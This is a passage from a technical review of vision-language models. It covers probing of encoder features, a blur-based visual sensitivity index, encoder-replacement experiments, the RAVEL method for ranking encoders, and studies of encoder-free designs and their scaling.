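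More recent models show the same pattern. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on drawings in which a line segment points towards one of several numbered dots. A linear probe recovered the line's angle with an average error of 2.2 degrees from the encoder and 2.4 degrees from the features after the connector. A linear readout of the encoder missed the right dot by 0.71 dots on average, whereas the model's own answers missed by 4.2 or 5.6, depending on the question. The probes used only 68 images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast is large. The model's errors also resemble a bias people show when they mentally extend a line. This resemblance is easier to explain by how the model processes the angle than by random loss in the encoder.

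With diagrams, the loss can occur late in the language model. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), probes could read every tested fact from single vectors in the encoder, and the facts stayed readable from the visual tokens inside the language model. Some of the facts did not reach the final layer, from which the model produces its answer.

### Blurring the evidence

These probes all show that a fact is readable, but not whether the model uses it. One way to test that is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) did this for six open models, including versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL.

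The procedure starts with the question. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", software extracts the word "spoon", an object detector draws a box around the spoon, and a third program traces its outline. Zhang then blurred that region and compared the model's predictions before and after, using a measure called the Visual Sensitivity Index:

$$\text{VSI} = \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\sigma) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p_\sigma(t)}$$

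Here p(t) is the probability that the next token is t given the original image, and p_σ(t) is the same probability given the blurred image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The index is zero if blurring has no effect.

Zhang calls a sample insensitive if the index is below 0.05. That still allows a visible shift. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% before the blur and 80% after it. With natural logarithms, the index is

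$$0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.037,$$

so the sample counts as insensitive. A fall from 90% to 50% would give 0.37.

Between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark. The models still used the images to some extent. When Zhang blurred the whole picture for one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% of samples stayed below the threshold. Different models tended to be insensitive on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40.

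Zhang then tested whether the encoders had registered the blur. He took the 83 of 200 samples on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive and trained a linear probe on each model's encoder to tell the blurred images from the originals. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time on images held out of training, against 50% for guessing. Yet the most probable next token changed on only 2% to 11% of the same 83 samples. Zhang concludes that the encoders carry the information but the path from there to the answer is "simply silent".

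I think this conclusion is too strong. The probe's success at detecting blur shows that the encoder's output changed when the evidence was blurred, but not that the output contained the answer to the question. The features could show that something near the middle of the picture lost its sharp edges without showing whether it was a spoon or a fork.

Comparing the probe's accuracy with the share of changed answers also exaggerates the gap. Zhang subtracts the second from the first and gets 0.66 to 0.71, but guessing alone would contribute 0.50 to that difference. On samples where Qwen3-VL-8B responded to the blur, the probes reached 86% to 91%, so the blur was easier to detect in those features. Some answers may have stayed the same because the features changed less. Qwen3-VL-8B's figure of 2% is also low partly because Zhang chose the samples for that model's lack of response. The figures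 for the other five models, 6% to 11%, are more informative.

An answer that stays the same after blurring can also be correct. A spoon may still be recognizable, or the rest of the table may make it obvious. Some questions in POPE, the benchmark about named objects, concern absent objects, which have no correct region to blur. The detector still found a region for more than 97% of POPE samples, so some of those regions were probably irrelevant.

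### Insensitivity as a warning signal

The index might help an operator spot answers that are likely to be wrong, even if it doesn't locate the fault. Zhang's results on this are mixed. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, 10.5% of answers were wrong in the least sensitive fifth of samples, and none were wrong in the most sensitive fifth. The relationship reversed on the paired-image benchmark MMVP, where the error rate was 15% in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive.

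Zhang scores a warning signal by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The index did best with Qwen2.5-VL-32B on a multiple-choice reasoning benchmark, scoring 0.85 on mathematics and 0.87 on science, but these scores come from only 34 and 46 questions and from blurring the whole image. With LLaVA-1.5, the index scored 0.29 on mathematics, meaning the insensitive answers were more often right.

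The model's own probability for its answer was the best signal in ten of 18 pairings of model and perceptual benchmark. A combination of signals that included the index was best in seven, and the index alone was best in one. An operator would therefore have to check the index for each model and task before relying on it. It seems most useful as a supplement when a model's probabilities are unreliable.

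### Readable, but would it have helped?

A probe can succeed by using a pattern that plays no role in the model's answer. One way to test for this is to compare the features with the complete model on each question. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* does this for LLaVA-OneVision 7B, using the vectors that the language model's attention retrieves from the visual tokens. On 33.3% of questions about matching art styles, comparing these vectors directly gave the right answer while the model gave the wrong one. The figure was 18.5% for visual similarity and 7.5% for matching points between objects.

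Some of the observed 33.3% would happen by luck. The model got 46.2% of the art questions wrong, and since each has two options, random guessing would get half of those right, or 23.1% of all art questions. The observed figure is 10.2 percentage points higher than that. For visual similarity, luck alone would give about 10%.

The results for matching points look quite different. The model got 64% of these questions wrong. Random guessing among the four options would correct a quarter of those errors, or 16% of all questions, but the features corrected only 7.5%, so they mostly failed on the same questions as the model. An extraction bottleneck of the kind this comparison can reveal therefore doesn't explain much of the failure. The same model can evidently have an extraction bottleneck on one task and lack good features for another.

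Intervening inside the language model gives more direct evidence about whether it uses the visual detail it receives. Attention weights each visual token by comparing a query with the token's keys, which are vectors. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* reports that some of these keys are nearly identical for every image. Blocking text tokens from attending to those keys in the last ten layers raised the POPE score from 78.1 to 81.2. The encoder and its features were unchanged, so the errors this removed must have arisen in the language model. The three-point gain doesn't show how many of the remaining errors also arose there.

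### When a probe fails

A small example shows how a linear probe can miss a fact that the features contain. Suppose one feature, u, is 1 if a car faces left and −1 if it faces right, and another, v, records the direction of the arrow painted on its lane in the same way. The car is going the right way if u and v are equal. A linear probe would need weights and an offset for which

$$w_1 + w_2 + b > 0, \qquad -w_1 - w_2 + b > 0,$$
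$$w_1 - w_2 + b < 0, \qquad -w_1 + w_2 + b < 0.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives b > 0, and adding the last two gives b < 0, so no such probe exists. But the product uv gives the answer exactly, and a language model can learn to compute it.

Something similar seems to happen with charts. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) first tests whether CLIP can pick a true caption over a false one. This is also a linear readout, since the match score x·y is a sum of the image's features weighted by the numbers in the caption's embedding. On FigureQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about charts, CLIP chose correctly 48.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. That score alone doesn't show that the charts' details are missing from CLIP's image features.

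A complete model built on the same CLIP encoder scored 78.4% on FigureQA after training on 250,000 chart examples with the encoder frozen. With a randomly weighted encoder instead, the model failed to learn, so the useful information must have come from CLIP's features.

To test how much the encoder still limited the model, Liu and colleagues retrained CLIP on about eight million captions, most of them for charts, and added false captions that differed from the true ones in a detail such as a number. The averages below cover all their chart benchmarks, using a 13-billion-parameter language model and an encoder kept frozen while the complete model was trained.

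| Encoder | Chart training for the complete model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | No | 25.9 |
| Original CLIP | Yes | 53.2 |
| Retrained CLIP | Yes | 56.0 |

Training the later parts of the model to read the features added 27 points, and improving the features added about three more. This suggests that both the features and the model's ability to read them were bottlenecks, and that the second was the larger one. The two effects can't be cleanly separated, though, because chart training also teaches a model what kind of answer the benchmarks expect, and Liu and colleagues give no result for the retrained encoder without chart training.

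The better encoder helped a smaller language model more. When training also adjusted the encoder, its advantage was 2.6 points with the 13-billion-parameter language model and 5.0 points with a 3.8-billion-parameter one. The advantage also shrank as training data grew. On one set of bar-chart questions, it fell from over five points early in training to about one point after 800,000 examples, when models using the original CLIP reached up to 95% accuracy. On a harder set, it fell from over six points to four. An advantage that disappears with more training suggests that the original features contained the detail, but in a form that took longer to learn to use. The four points that remained on the harder set could reflect detail that CLIP had lost, but more training might have reduced them too.

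Connectors can also make a fact easier to read. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested whether probes could read an object's identity and its usual colour, such as yellow for a banana, from models shown greyscale pictures. In two models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, both facts were hard to read from the encoder but became readable after the connector. The usual colour might come from knowledge stored in the connector, but the connector gets information about the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's features must have already contained the object's identity in a form that the first probe missed.

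Other details are hard to recover at every stage. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), linear probes recovered spatial cues and object names almost perfectly from every model's visual tokens, but recovered colour and foreground-background cues only weakly at any depth. The weakly recovered cues are better candidates for an encoder bottleneck, although a more flexible probe might recover them.

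### Can a language model repair weak features?

If a language model can extract facts that a linear probe misses, it may also make up for some of the encoder's failures. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* by deliberately damaging the CLIP encoder in several LLaVA-type models. They measured how well the models identified parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. A patch of fur rarely shows by itself that it belongs to an ear, so the task depends on combining the patch with its surroundings.

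To measure identification, they took a patch's vector from inside the language model and applied the model's final word-predicting step to it directly. This ranks every entry in the vocabulary. If the correct word has rank R among |V| entries, with 1 as the top rank, the score is

$$r = 1 - \frac{\log R}{\log |V|}$$

and each part receives the best score among its patches. The main models averaged around 80% or more on this scale when undamaged.

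Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between a part's patches and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the language model made little difference to the score, because the encoder had already combined the patches. Blocking it in both components lowered the score a lot. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the score recovered most of that loss, so the language model had done much of the combining. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA recovered more than the smaller models.

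The recovery depended on which encoder layers Takishita and colleagues blocked. The largest model's score was almost normal when they blocked attention in the last six of 24 layers, but blocking it in the last 18 lowered the score about as much as blocking it in all 24. They infer that the first six layers do essential processing that the language model can't replace. But their result seems to point to layers 7 to 18, since leaving the first six intact made almost no difference.

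A language model can make this kind of repair only when the details it needs reach it. The experiment stopped patches from exchanging information, but the language model still received a vector for every patch and could combine them. A language model couldn't recover a distant pedestrian whose outline disappeared when the image was shrunk. Fu and colleagues saw a similar limit in InternVL, which failed on tasks that its encoder's features could not easily support. Takishita and colleagues tested only ordinary animals and people, so their results don't show whether a language model would correctly fill in a weak region with unusual contents, such as a small lesion in otherwise healthy tissue.

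## How much does a better encoder improve the whole model?

Probes can show that an encoder's features contain a detail, but someone choosing between two encoders for a medical tool wants to know whether the tool's answers will improve. The direct way to find out is to build two models with the same language model and training data but different encoders, and compare their answers. Any difference larger than the usual variation between training runs must then come from the encoder and how well it works with the rest of the model.

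Such comparisons never isolate the encoder completely. Each encoder needs its own connector, and training usually adjusts the language model too, so only the initial language model and the training recipe stay the same. An encoder's earlier training can also give it an advantage. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) compares a new encoder with one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family that had already been trained alongside a language model. To make the comparison fairer, the new encoder's developers first trained it with a small language model, then removed that model and gave both encoders the same instruction training.

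### Replacing CLIP in LLaVA

The most informative replacement experiment concerns telling apart visually similar categories (fine-grained classification). *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) gives the example of a blind person asking whether a mushroom is safe to eat. If the model mistakes a destroying angel for a button mushroom, the person could die, however well the model reasons about toxicity.

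The study used four sets of labelled photographs: flowers, pets, food and the general ImageNet collection. Each photograph became a question with five options. For most questions, the four wrong options were those that a separate CLIP-type model ranked as most plausible. For comparison, the study also averaged scores on three general benchmarks of questions about images.

Ghosh and colleagues then replaced LLaVA-1.5's encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, with DFN-CLIP ViT-H/14, which is better at recognizing objects. They repeated the swap with several language models of about seven billion parameters. In some runs they skipped connector pretraining, the early stage that trains only the connector, on captioned images. The encoder's weights stayed frozen throughout. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, calculated from their results.

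| Language model | Captions for connector pretraining | Fine-grained | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | None | +3.7 | −1.3 |
| Vicuna | None | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2 | None | +5.4 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | None | +2.0 | −5.0 |
| Vicuna | LLaVA | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2 | LLaVA | +5.0 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | LLaVA | +7.0 | +1.0 |
| Vicuna | PixMo | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2 | PixMo | +6.1 | +1.8 |

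With connector pretraining, the new encoder raised fine-grained scores by 4.5 points on average and general scores by 1.2. Without it, fine-grained scores rose by 2.8 points and general scores fell by 2.5. The smallest differences may be noise, since a rerun of LLaVA-1.5 scored 57.9 on the fine-grained tests against 59.3 for the released model. But the general score fell in all four runs without connector pretraining and rose in all five with it. Whether the same frozen features raised or lowered general scores therefore depended on how well the rest of the model had learned to use them.

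The experiment can't show which property of DFN-CLIP helped. DFN-CLIP is larger than CLIP ViT-L/14, was trained on different data, and takes 378-pixel images instead of 336-pixel ones, which gives the language model 729 visual tokens instead of 576.

Replacing the language model raised scores more than replacing the encoder did, and more evenly across the two kinds of test. Moving from Vicuna to Qwen2 raised fine-grained scores by 7.5 points and general scores by 7.4. Those averages include runs without connector pretraining, where the language model made an unusually large difference. Among the eight models that combine Vicuna or Qwen2 with either encoder and either set of captions, the better language model added 5.6 points on the fine-grained tests and the better encoder added 3.9. On the general tests, the better language model added 6.8 points and the better encoder just over 1.

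The better encoder helped mainly with fine-grained recognition, but even there the language model mattered more. The two also seem to reinforce each other. With connector pretraining, the new encoder added about two points with Vicuna and more than five with Qwen2. Perhaps a more detailed encoding of a petal helps only if the language model can match the petal to the right flower. This pattern doesn't always hold, because in the chart experiments of Liu, Zeng and colleagues the better encoder helped the smaller language model more.

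Changes to training could improve the model as much as swapping the encoder. When Ghosh and colleagues also trained the language model during the caption stage, the model with Qwen2 and DFN-CLIP rose from 68.0 to 73.4 on the fine-grained tests. Better captions had a much smaller effect. PixMo's captions average 169 words, compared with about ten for LLaVA's, but using them lowered fine-grained scores by 1.6 points and raised general scores by 0.4.

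Qwen2-VL, which starts from the same encoder and language model, scored 85.5 after the same final instruction training. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 12-point gap to Qwen2-VL's much longer pretraining, on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of a few hundred million. This explanation is plausible, but Qwen2-VL also has a different architecture, and its longer training may have improved the encoder.

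Tested alone on matching each photograph to the five category names, CLIP averaged 86.7% and DFN-CLIP about 92.5%. The complete models with Qwen2 scored 63.0% and 68.0%, respectively. Most of the encoder's improvement carried over to the complete model's answers, but the complete model scored about 24 points below its encoder in both cases. A model limited mainly by its encoder would score much closer to it. The text network that comes with CLIP-type models gave the encoders some help on this test, because it learned the category names together with the pictures.

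### Encoder size against training method

In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked at encoder size and training separately. They trained classifiers on the encoders' features to recognize birds, dogs, cars and other categories, so the results describe the features, not the answers of complete models.

Size made little difference. Going from DINOv2-B to DINOv2-L raised average accuracy by 0.6 points, and going on to DINOv2-G added 0.3, although each step more than triples the number of parameters. Features from InternVL's six-billion-parameter encoder did no better than DINOv2-L's. (Oquab and colleagues trained the smaller DINOv2 encoders to imitate the largest, which probably narrows the differences between them.)

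Training on more images didn't guarantee a higher ranking either. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images and EVA-CLIP, a descendant of CLIP, on more than two billion, yet EVA-CLIP was no better at fine-grained classification or retrieval. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the careful selection of DINOv2's images.

In that analysis, contrastive training of the kind CLIP uses, which pushes mismatched items apart, made categories easier to separate. Encoders that learned mainly by filling in hidden parts of their input or by generating text did worse. DINOv2-B scored 8.1 points higher on birds and 9.5 points higher on dogs than BEiT3-L, a larger encoder that learned by filling in hidden parts. When one classifier had to cover several kinds of object, EVA-CLIP's accuracy fell by 2.0 points and BEiT3's by 7.4.

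The explanation makes sense, because filling in a hidden patch of feathers doesn't directly train an encoder to tell two species apart. But the evidence for it is less clear. Yu and colleagues count DINOv2 as contrastive, though its main losses train a student network to match a teacher network, not to push mismatched pairs apart. BEiT3's training data also included only 36 million image-text pairs, so its training method isn't its only disadvantage.

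The connector also affects separability. LLaVA's connector lowered classification accuracy by 3.4 points on average, and by 6.6 on birds. Yu and colleagues suspected that its training captions were too coarse, using "dog" for a picture of a particular breed. Retraining the connector on captions that named the exact category recovered 2.6 points on dogs and 1.7 on cars. After further fine-tuning, the complete model's answers improved by 1.1 and 1.2 points respectively, with no change to the encoder.

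In some domains, a better encoder can add little. When a classifier used LLaVA's features to sort aircraft photographed from above into 27 types, it was right 94.8% of the time, but the complete model answered only 60.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly. On ordinary aircraft photographs, by contrast, Qwen2.5-VL answered 94.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while a classifier using its features was right 62.1% of the time. Yu and colleagues interpret the classifier's lower score as a sign of weak features, but the classifier had to choose among 100 types, and the model could hardly have answered so well if its features lacked the necessary detail.

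Size has a larger effect in complete models. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* pairs each of 70 encoders with each of three language models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, for a total of 210 models. All had the same two-stage training, with the encoder frozen. The table gives some of their average scores on 11 benchmarks. MetaCLIP, like SigLIP 2, learns from captions, and Web-SSL MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

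| Encoder | With Qwen2.5 | With Qwen3 | With SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 38.8 | 36.3 | 32.3 |
| DINOv2-B | 41.3 | 34.0 | 32.1 |
| DINOv2-L | 43.1 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| DINOv2-G | 44.4 | 40.5 | 35.0 |
| MetaCLIP-B | 44.7 | 43.9 | 37.1 |
| MetaCLIP-G | 49.9 | 47.7 | 43.2 |
| Web-SSL MAE, 300 million parameters | 33.6 | 28.9 | 29.3 |
| Web-SSL MAE, 3 billion parameters | 36.1 | 30.6 | 25.3 |
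| SigLIP 2-B, 224 pixels | 47.8 | 46.6 | 38.9 |

The largest encoder in a family usually beat the smallest. For MetaCLIP, the gap was about four to six points. Differences between training methods were larger. The small SigLIP 2 encoder beat DINOv2-G with all three language models, despite having less than a tenth as many parameters. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that language models make poor use of DINOv2's features.

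Compared with the original CLIP at 224 pixels, the best of the 70 encoders raised the average score by 5.2 points with Qwen2.5, 6.7 with Qwen3 and 5.4 with SmolLM2. These figures slightly overstate the gain, because choosing the best encoder after seeing the scores favours lucky training runs. Some runs were clearly unlucky. SigLIP 2-L at 512 pixels scored 54.5 with Qwen2.5 but 39.2 with Qwen3, and its score for reading text in photographs fell from 45.5 to 12.1. The 384-pixel version reached 52.6 with Qwen3. The 512-pixel encoder produced identical features for both language models, so the failure must have arisen after the encoder.

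*NaViL* (2025) reports a similar limit on the benefit of a larger encoder in models that learn to process images and text together. With the language model fixed, each increase in encoder size reduced prediction error by less than the one before, whereas enlarging the language model kept helping. None of these comparisons settles whether a model needs a separately pretrained encoder, and *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) notes that most controlled studies do not test this.

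### Predicting the score without training the model

Training a complete model for every candidate encoder takes a lot of compute. The 210 models were built to test RAVEL, a method that needs less compute and uses an encoder's features to predict how well a complete model built on it will score. RAVEL is based on the idea that an encoder suits a language model if both group the same things together. When two photographs have similar features, their captions should also have similar vectors inside the language model.

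RAVEL starts with 1,000 captioned images. The encoder turns each image into patch vectors, and the language model turns each caption into one vector, the average over its tokens in the second-to-last layer. RAVEL then rescales both sets of vectors by a method called whitening:

$$\tilde z = (\Lambda + \epsilon I)^{-1/2}\,U^{\top}(z-\mu)$$

Here z is a vector, μ is the average vector, U holds the directions along which the vectors vary, Λ holds the variance along each direction, and I is the identity matrix. The formula shrinks directions with large variance and stretches those with small variance, so that a few strong directions can't dominate every comparison. The constant ε, set to 0.0001, limits the stretching because much of the variation in a low-variance direction could be noise. For example, a direction with a variance of one millionth is stretched by a factor of about 100 instead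 of 1,000.

To compare images i and j, RAVEL finds the best match in j for every patch of i, and the reverse, and averages the similarities:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{a}\max_{b}\cos(p_{ia},p_{jb}) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{b}\max_{a}\cos(p_{jb},p_{ia})\right]$$

where M is the number of patches per image and each p is a whitened patch vector. Two photographs of motorcycles can thus match on the motorcycles even if their backgrounds differ. For captions, RAVEL simply takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

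Finally, it lists the 100 nearest neighbours of each image and of each caption, and measures how far the lists overlap:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^v(i)\cap N^t(i)|}{k}$$

where n is 1,000, k is 100, and the two N's are the sets of neighbours by image and by caption. Identical lists would give a score of 1, and random ones about 0.1.

The next table shows the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the 70 encoders, which is 1 if the two rankings agree exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Alignment probing, which learns a linear map between images and text, was the strongest earlier method on average. MutualNN is the neighbour-overlap method that RAVEL extends.

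| Method | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for image classification | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| MutualNN | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Alignment probing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| RAVEL | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A linear probe ignores the language model, so it can't measure how well the encoder and language model fit together. Earlier methods that do compare images with text worked well on modest collections of similar encoders, but their correlations dropped as the collection became larger and more mixed. Encoders trained differently arrange their features differently, even when the models built on them score about the same.

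Whitening removes much of that difference. In one test, it raised the correlation of simple neighbour overlap, averaged over the three language models, from 0.19 to 0.78, and patch matching raised it to 0.85. Another earlier method, based on the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, compares the overall shape of the two sets of vectors without using the known pairs, so it can find a good fit between images and the wrong captions. In one check, its best fit matched fewer than 1% of images to their own captions.

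RAVEL's success doesn't show that it measures encoder quality in general. It predicts a ranking based on a plain average of 11 scores, and one of the two captioning scores varies far more than the rest. The 210 models range from under 2 to almost 86 on that score, but only from 26 to 38 on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions. Captioning therefore has a large influence on the ranking, which may give a method based on captions an advantage in predicting it.

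### Errors behind the averages

Of all 210 models, the one that combines Qwen2.5 with a SigLIP 2 encoder at 512 pixels has the highest average, 55.0, compared with 49.8 when the encoder is the original CLIP. Much of the gain comes from captioning and reading text. On POPE, the test about named objects, the model scores 84.9 with SigLIP 2 and 89.2 with CLIP. Anyone worried about reports of objects that aren't there might therefore prefer CLIP, despite its lower average.

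The same SigLIP 2 encoder scored only 66.28 on POPE when paired with SmolLM2, and seven other models in the collection got the same score. The score is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 67 if half the objects were present. Eight identical scores so close to that figure suggest that these models answered "yes" almost every time, which would make their balanced accuracy about 50%.

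Even a real gain in accuracy on the relevant task doesn't show which errors remain. When Ghosh and colleagues swapped the encoder, accuracy rose from 63% to 68%. The new model may have corrected five answers in every hundred and made no new errors, or corrected 20 and made 15 new errors. If those new errors included misidentified poisonous mushrooms, the new model would be more dangerous despite its higher score.

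A few studies examine particular kinds of error. *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (2026) reports that replacing LLaVA-1.5's 224-pixel CLIP encoder with the 336-pixel version improved two scores for resisting hallucination by 1.2 and 3.1 points. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) divides hallucinations into ten types and finds that the choice of encoder significantly affects them.

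Confidence receives even less attention in these replacement experiments, whose accuracy scores count a wrong answer given with 99% confidence the same as one given with 51%. An operator would be far more likely to catch the less confident error. Average scores on clean images also don't measure the main purpose of some encoders, such as those trained to withstand adversarial perturbations. For a tool that reads scans, a more useful experiment would swap the encoder, count the missed tumours, and record how confident the model was in each miss.

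## Does a model need a separate encoder at all?

The comparisons so far mostly involved pretrained encoders. Some developers now skip the pretraining. Moonshot trained Kimi K3's encoder from scratch together with the language model. Encoder-free models go further and feed image patches almost directly into the language model. If these designs work as well, engineers can do without a separately trained encoder, and its quality cannot be what limits reliability in every vision-language model.

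### Patches without an encoder

Gemma 4 12B cuts an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each holding 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 numbers. According to Google DeepMind, one large matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters replaces the 550-million-parameter encoder used in the largest Gemma 4 model. A further step adds each patch's position, giving a visual token of 3,840 numbers. The language model's own 48 layers do the remaining visual processing.

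Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, has no separate encoder and puts each 40-pixel patch through a small four-layer network, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026). Fuyu, EVE, NEO and Mono-InternVL are also encoder-free. However, Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, has a separate encoder again.

Detail can still be lost before the first layer of the language model. A linear map from 6,912 numbers to 3,840 discards at least 3,072 independent directions of change, so some different patches must get the same token. This may matter little in practice, since neighbouring pixels are usually alike. But the pedestrian at 50 metres, about 33 pixels tall and 10 wide, can fit inside one patch, and a single matrix multiplication then has to preserve any sign of which way that person is facing.

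### Pretraining at equal cost

Comparing published models can't show whether encoder pretraining is worthwhile, because the models also differ in data, size and compute. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, a November 2026 study from Meta and New York University, trained every component from scratch on common data and compared models at matched lifetime compute. Lifetime compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in all the training stages that produce a model, including any encoder pretraining, which most earlier comparisons did not count. It excludes the final instruction training, which was the same for every model.

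The main comparison used a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder and a computing budget of 1.04 × 10²² operations. The pretrained encoders used 15% of that budget before the complete model's training began. WebSSL learns from images alone, MetaCLIP learns as CLIP does, and Cap and CapPa learn by writing captions. The scores are percentages, and the last two columns come from the complete models.

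| Encoder | Linear probe on ImageNet | 16 image benchmarks | Text and charts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | – | 49.0 | 43.4 |
| WebSSL | 61.5 | 49.3 | 39.8 |
| Cap | 72.0 | 48.3 | 39.8 |
| MetaCLIP | 73.0 | 47.5 | 40.3 |
| CapPa | 69.6 | 47.2 | 40.1 |
| MetaCLIP, kept frozen | 73.0 | 45.5 | 36.6 |

Pretraining brought no clear benefit. The encoder trained from scratch had the worst probe score but produced the best complete model by a small margin. With a language model of four billion parameters, it led by more, with 51.2 against 48.1 for the best pretrained encoder, although pretraining took a larger share of the budget in that comparison, about 27%.

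When 60% of the compute went to encoder pretraining, the complete model fell clearly behind on both image and language benchmarks. This is not very surprising, since only 40% remained for training the complete model. A second experiment is more informative because it doesn't count pretraining toward the compute budget. It kept the complete model's training fixed and gave MetaCLIP up to 6.4 times as much pretraining. The encoder's probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the complete model's score fell from 43.2 to 41.6. With an encoder trained from scratch, the complete model scored 43.5.

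The study trained these encoders on the same pool of images as the complete models. It doesn't rule out that an encoder could still help if it were trained on images the complete model never gets, such as a hospital's archive of scans.

### Dropping the encoder altogether

Removing the encoder lowered scores. At a smaller budget, the model with a from-scratch encoder scored 44.4 on the image benchmarks, and the encoder-free model scored 39.0. The gap was 13 points on text and charts. Enlarging the language model by 0.4 billion parameters, the size of the encoder, did not help, and no enlarged version scored above 38.8.

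The same number of parameters did help when only visual tokens used them. Vision-only modules in the language model's first eight layers raised the score to 45.0, matching the encoder. In the last eight layers, they raised it to only 35.1. So the model benefited from early processing reserved for images, but didn't need a separate network for it.

Shukor and colleagues (2025) found no advantage for an encoder when they trained models with and without one from scratch. A low learning rate for the encoder may explain much of the disagreement with the Meta study. In that study, a model with a one-billion-parameter language model scored 36.3 with an encoder and 31.0 without one. Cutting the encoder's learning rate to a hundredth, as in Shukor and colleagues' setup, reduced the score with an encoder to 31.2.

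An encoder-free model can also match one with an encoder when given larger images. A patch network modelled on Inkling's and the encoder both reached 40.2, but the patch network used 640-pixel images and the encoder used 224-pixel images. Both produced 256 visual tokens.

### Would more compute close the gap?

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, predict that encoder-free models will catch up. They built a ladder of 11 language models with 1.1 to 44 billion parameters, of which between 71 million and 2.4 billion are active for any one token. They trained each size with and without a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder, using the same data and the same number of visual tokens. They then fitted the lowest loss reachable with a given amount of compute, C, to the formula

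$$L(C) = E + K\,C^{-\gamma}$$

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts text that accompanies images, and E is the part of it that no amount of compute removes. Chen and colleagues assume that E is the same for both designs. Encoder-free models started with a higher loss but improved faster, with γ at 0.378 against 0.300. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute at which the curves cross:

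$$C^* = \left(\frac{K_{\text{free}}}{K_{\text{encoder}}}\right)^{1/(\gamma_{\text{free}}-\gamma_{\text{encoder}})}$$

The estimate is 6.1 × 10²¹ operations, with an 80% interval from 4.2 × 10²¹ to 1.0 × 10²². It rises to 1.2 × 10²² if developers train each model on five times the optimal amount of data, as they often do to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Both figures are far below the roughly 10²⁵ operations that went into a recent flagship such as Kimi K2.5.

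However, the largest fitted budget was 10²¹, and at that budget encoder-free models still needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The prediction is also sensitive to small errors because the exponent in the second formula is about 13. If the ratio of the two K's were off by 10% and the γ's were unchanged, the crossing point would move by a factor of about 3.4.

Chen and colleagues also kept the encoder at about 400 million parameters while the language model grew. In the Meta study, both grew together, and encoder-free models needed about three times the compute at every size from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, with no sign of the gap narrowing. Part of the narrowing that Chen and colleagues observed may therefore have come from an encoder that was too small for the larger language models.

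The crossing point also depends on the kind of image. Chen and colleagues expect encoder-free models to catch up first on science and mathematics problems, then on charts, and much later on screenshots, scanned text and captions of photographs. Medical scans and road scenes probably resemble the later group, since little of their content can be reduced to symbols. In the largest pair tested on benchmarks, the encoder-free model averaged 51.2 and the model with an encoder averaged 57.7. On POPE, the test about named objects, they scored 61.8 and 71.6.

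### What the encoder adds

A falling loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model is getting better at using images, because it may just be getting better at predicting text. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, separated the two by scoring the same text with three versions of each image: the real one, one with its patches shuffled, and a plain grey one. They define

$$\text{global information} = L_{\text{grey}} - L_{\text{shuffled}}$$
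$$\text{layout information} = L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{real}}$$

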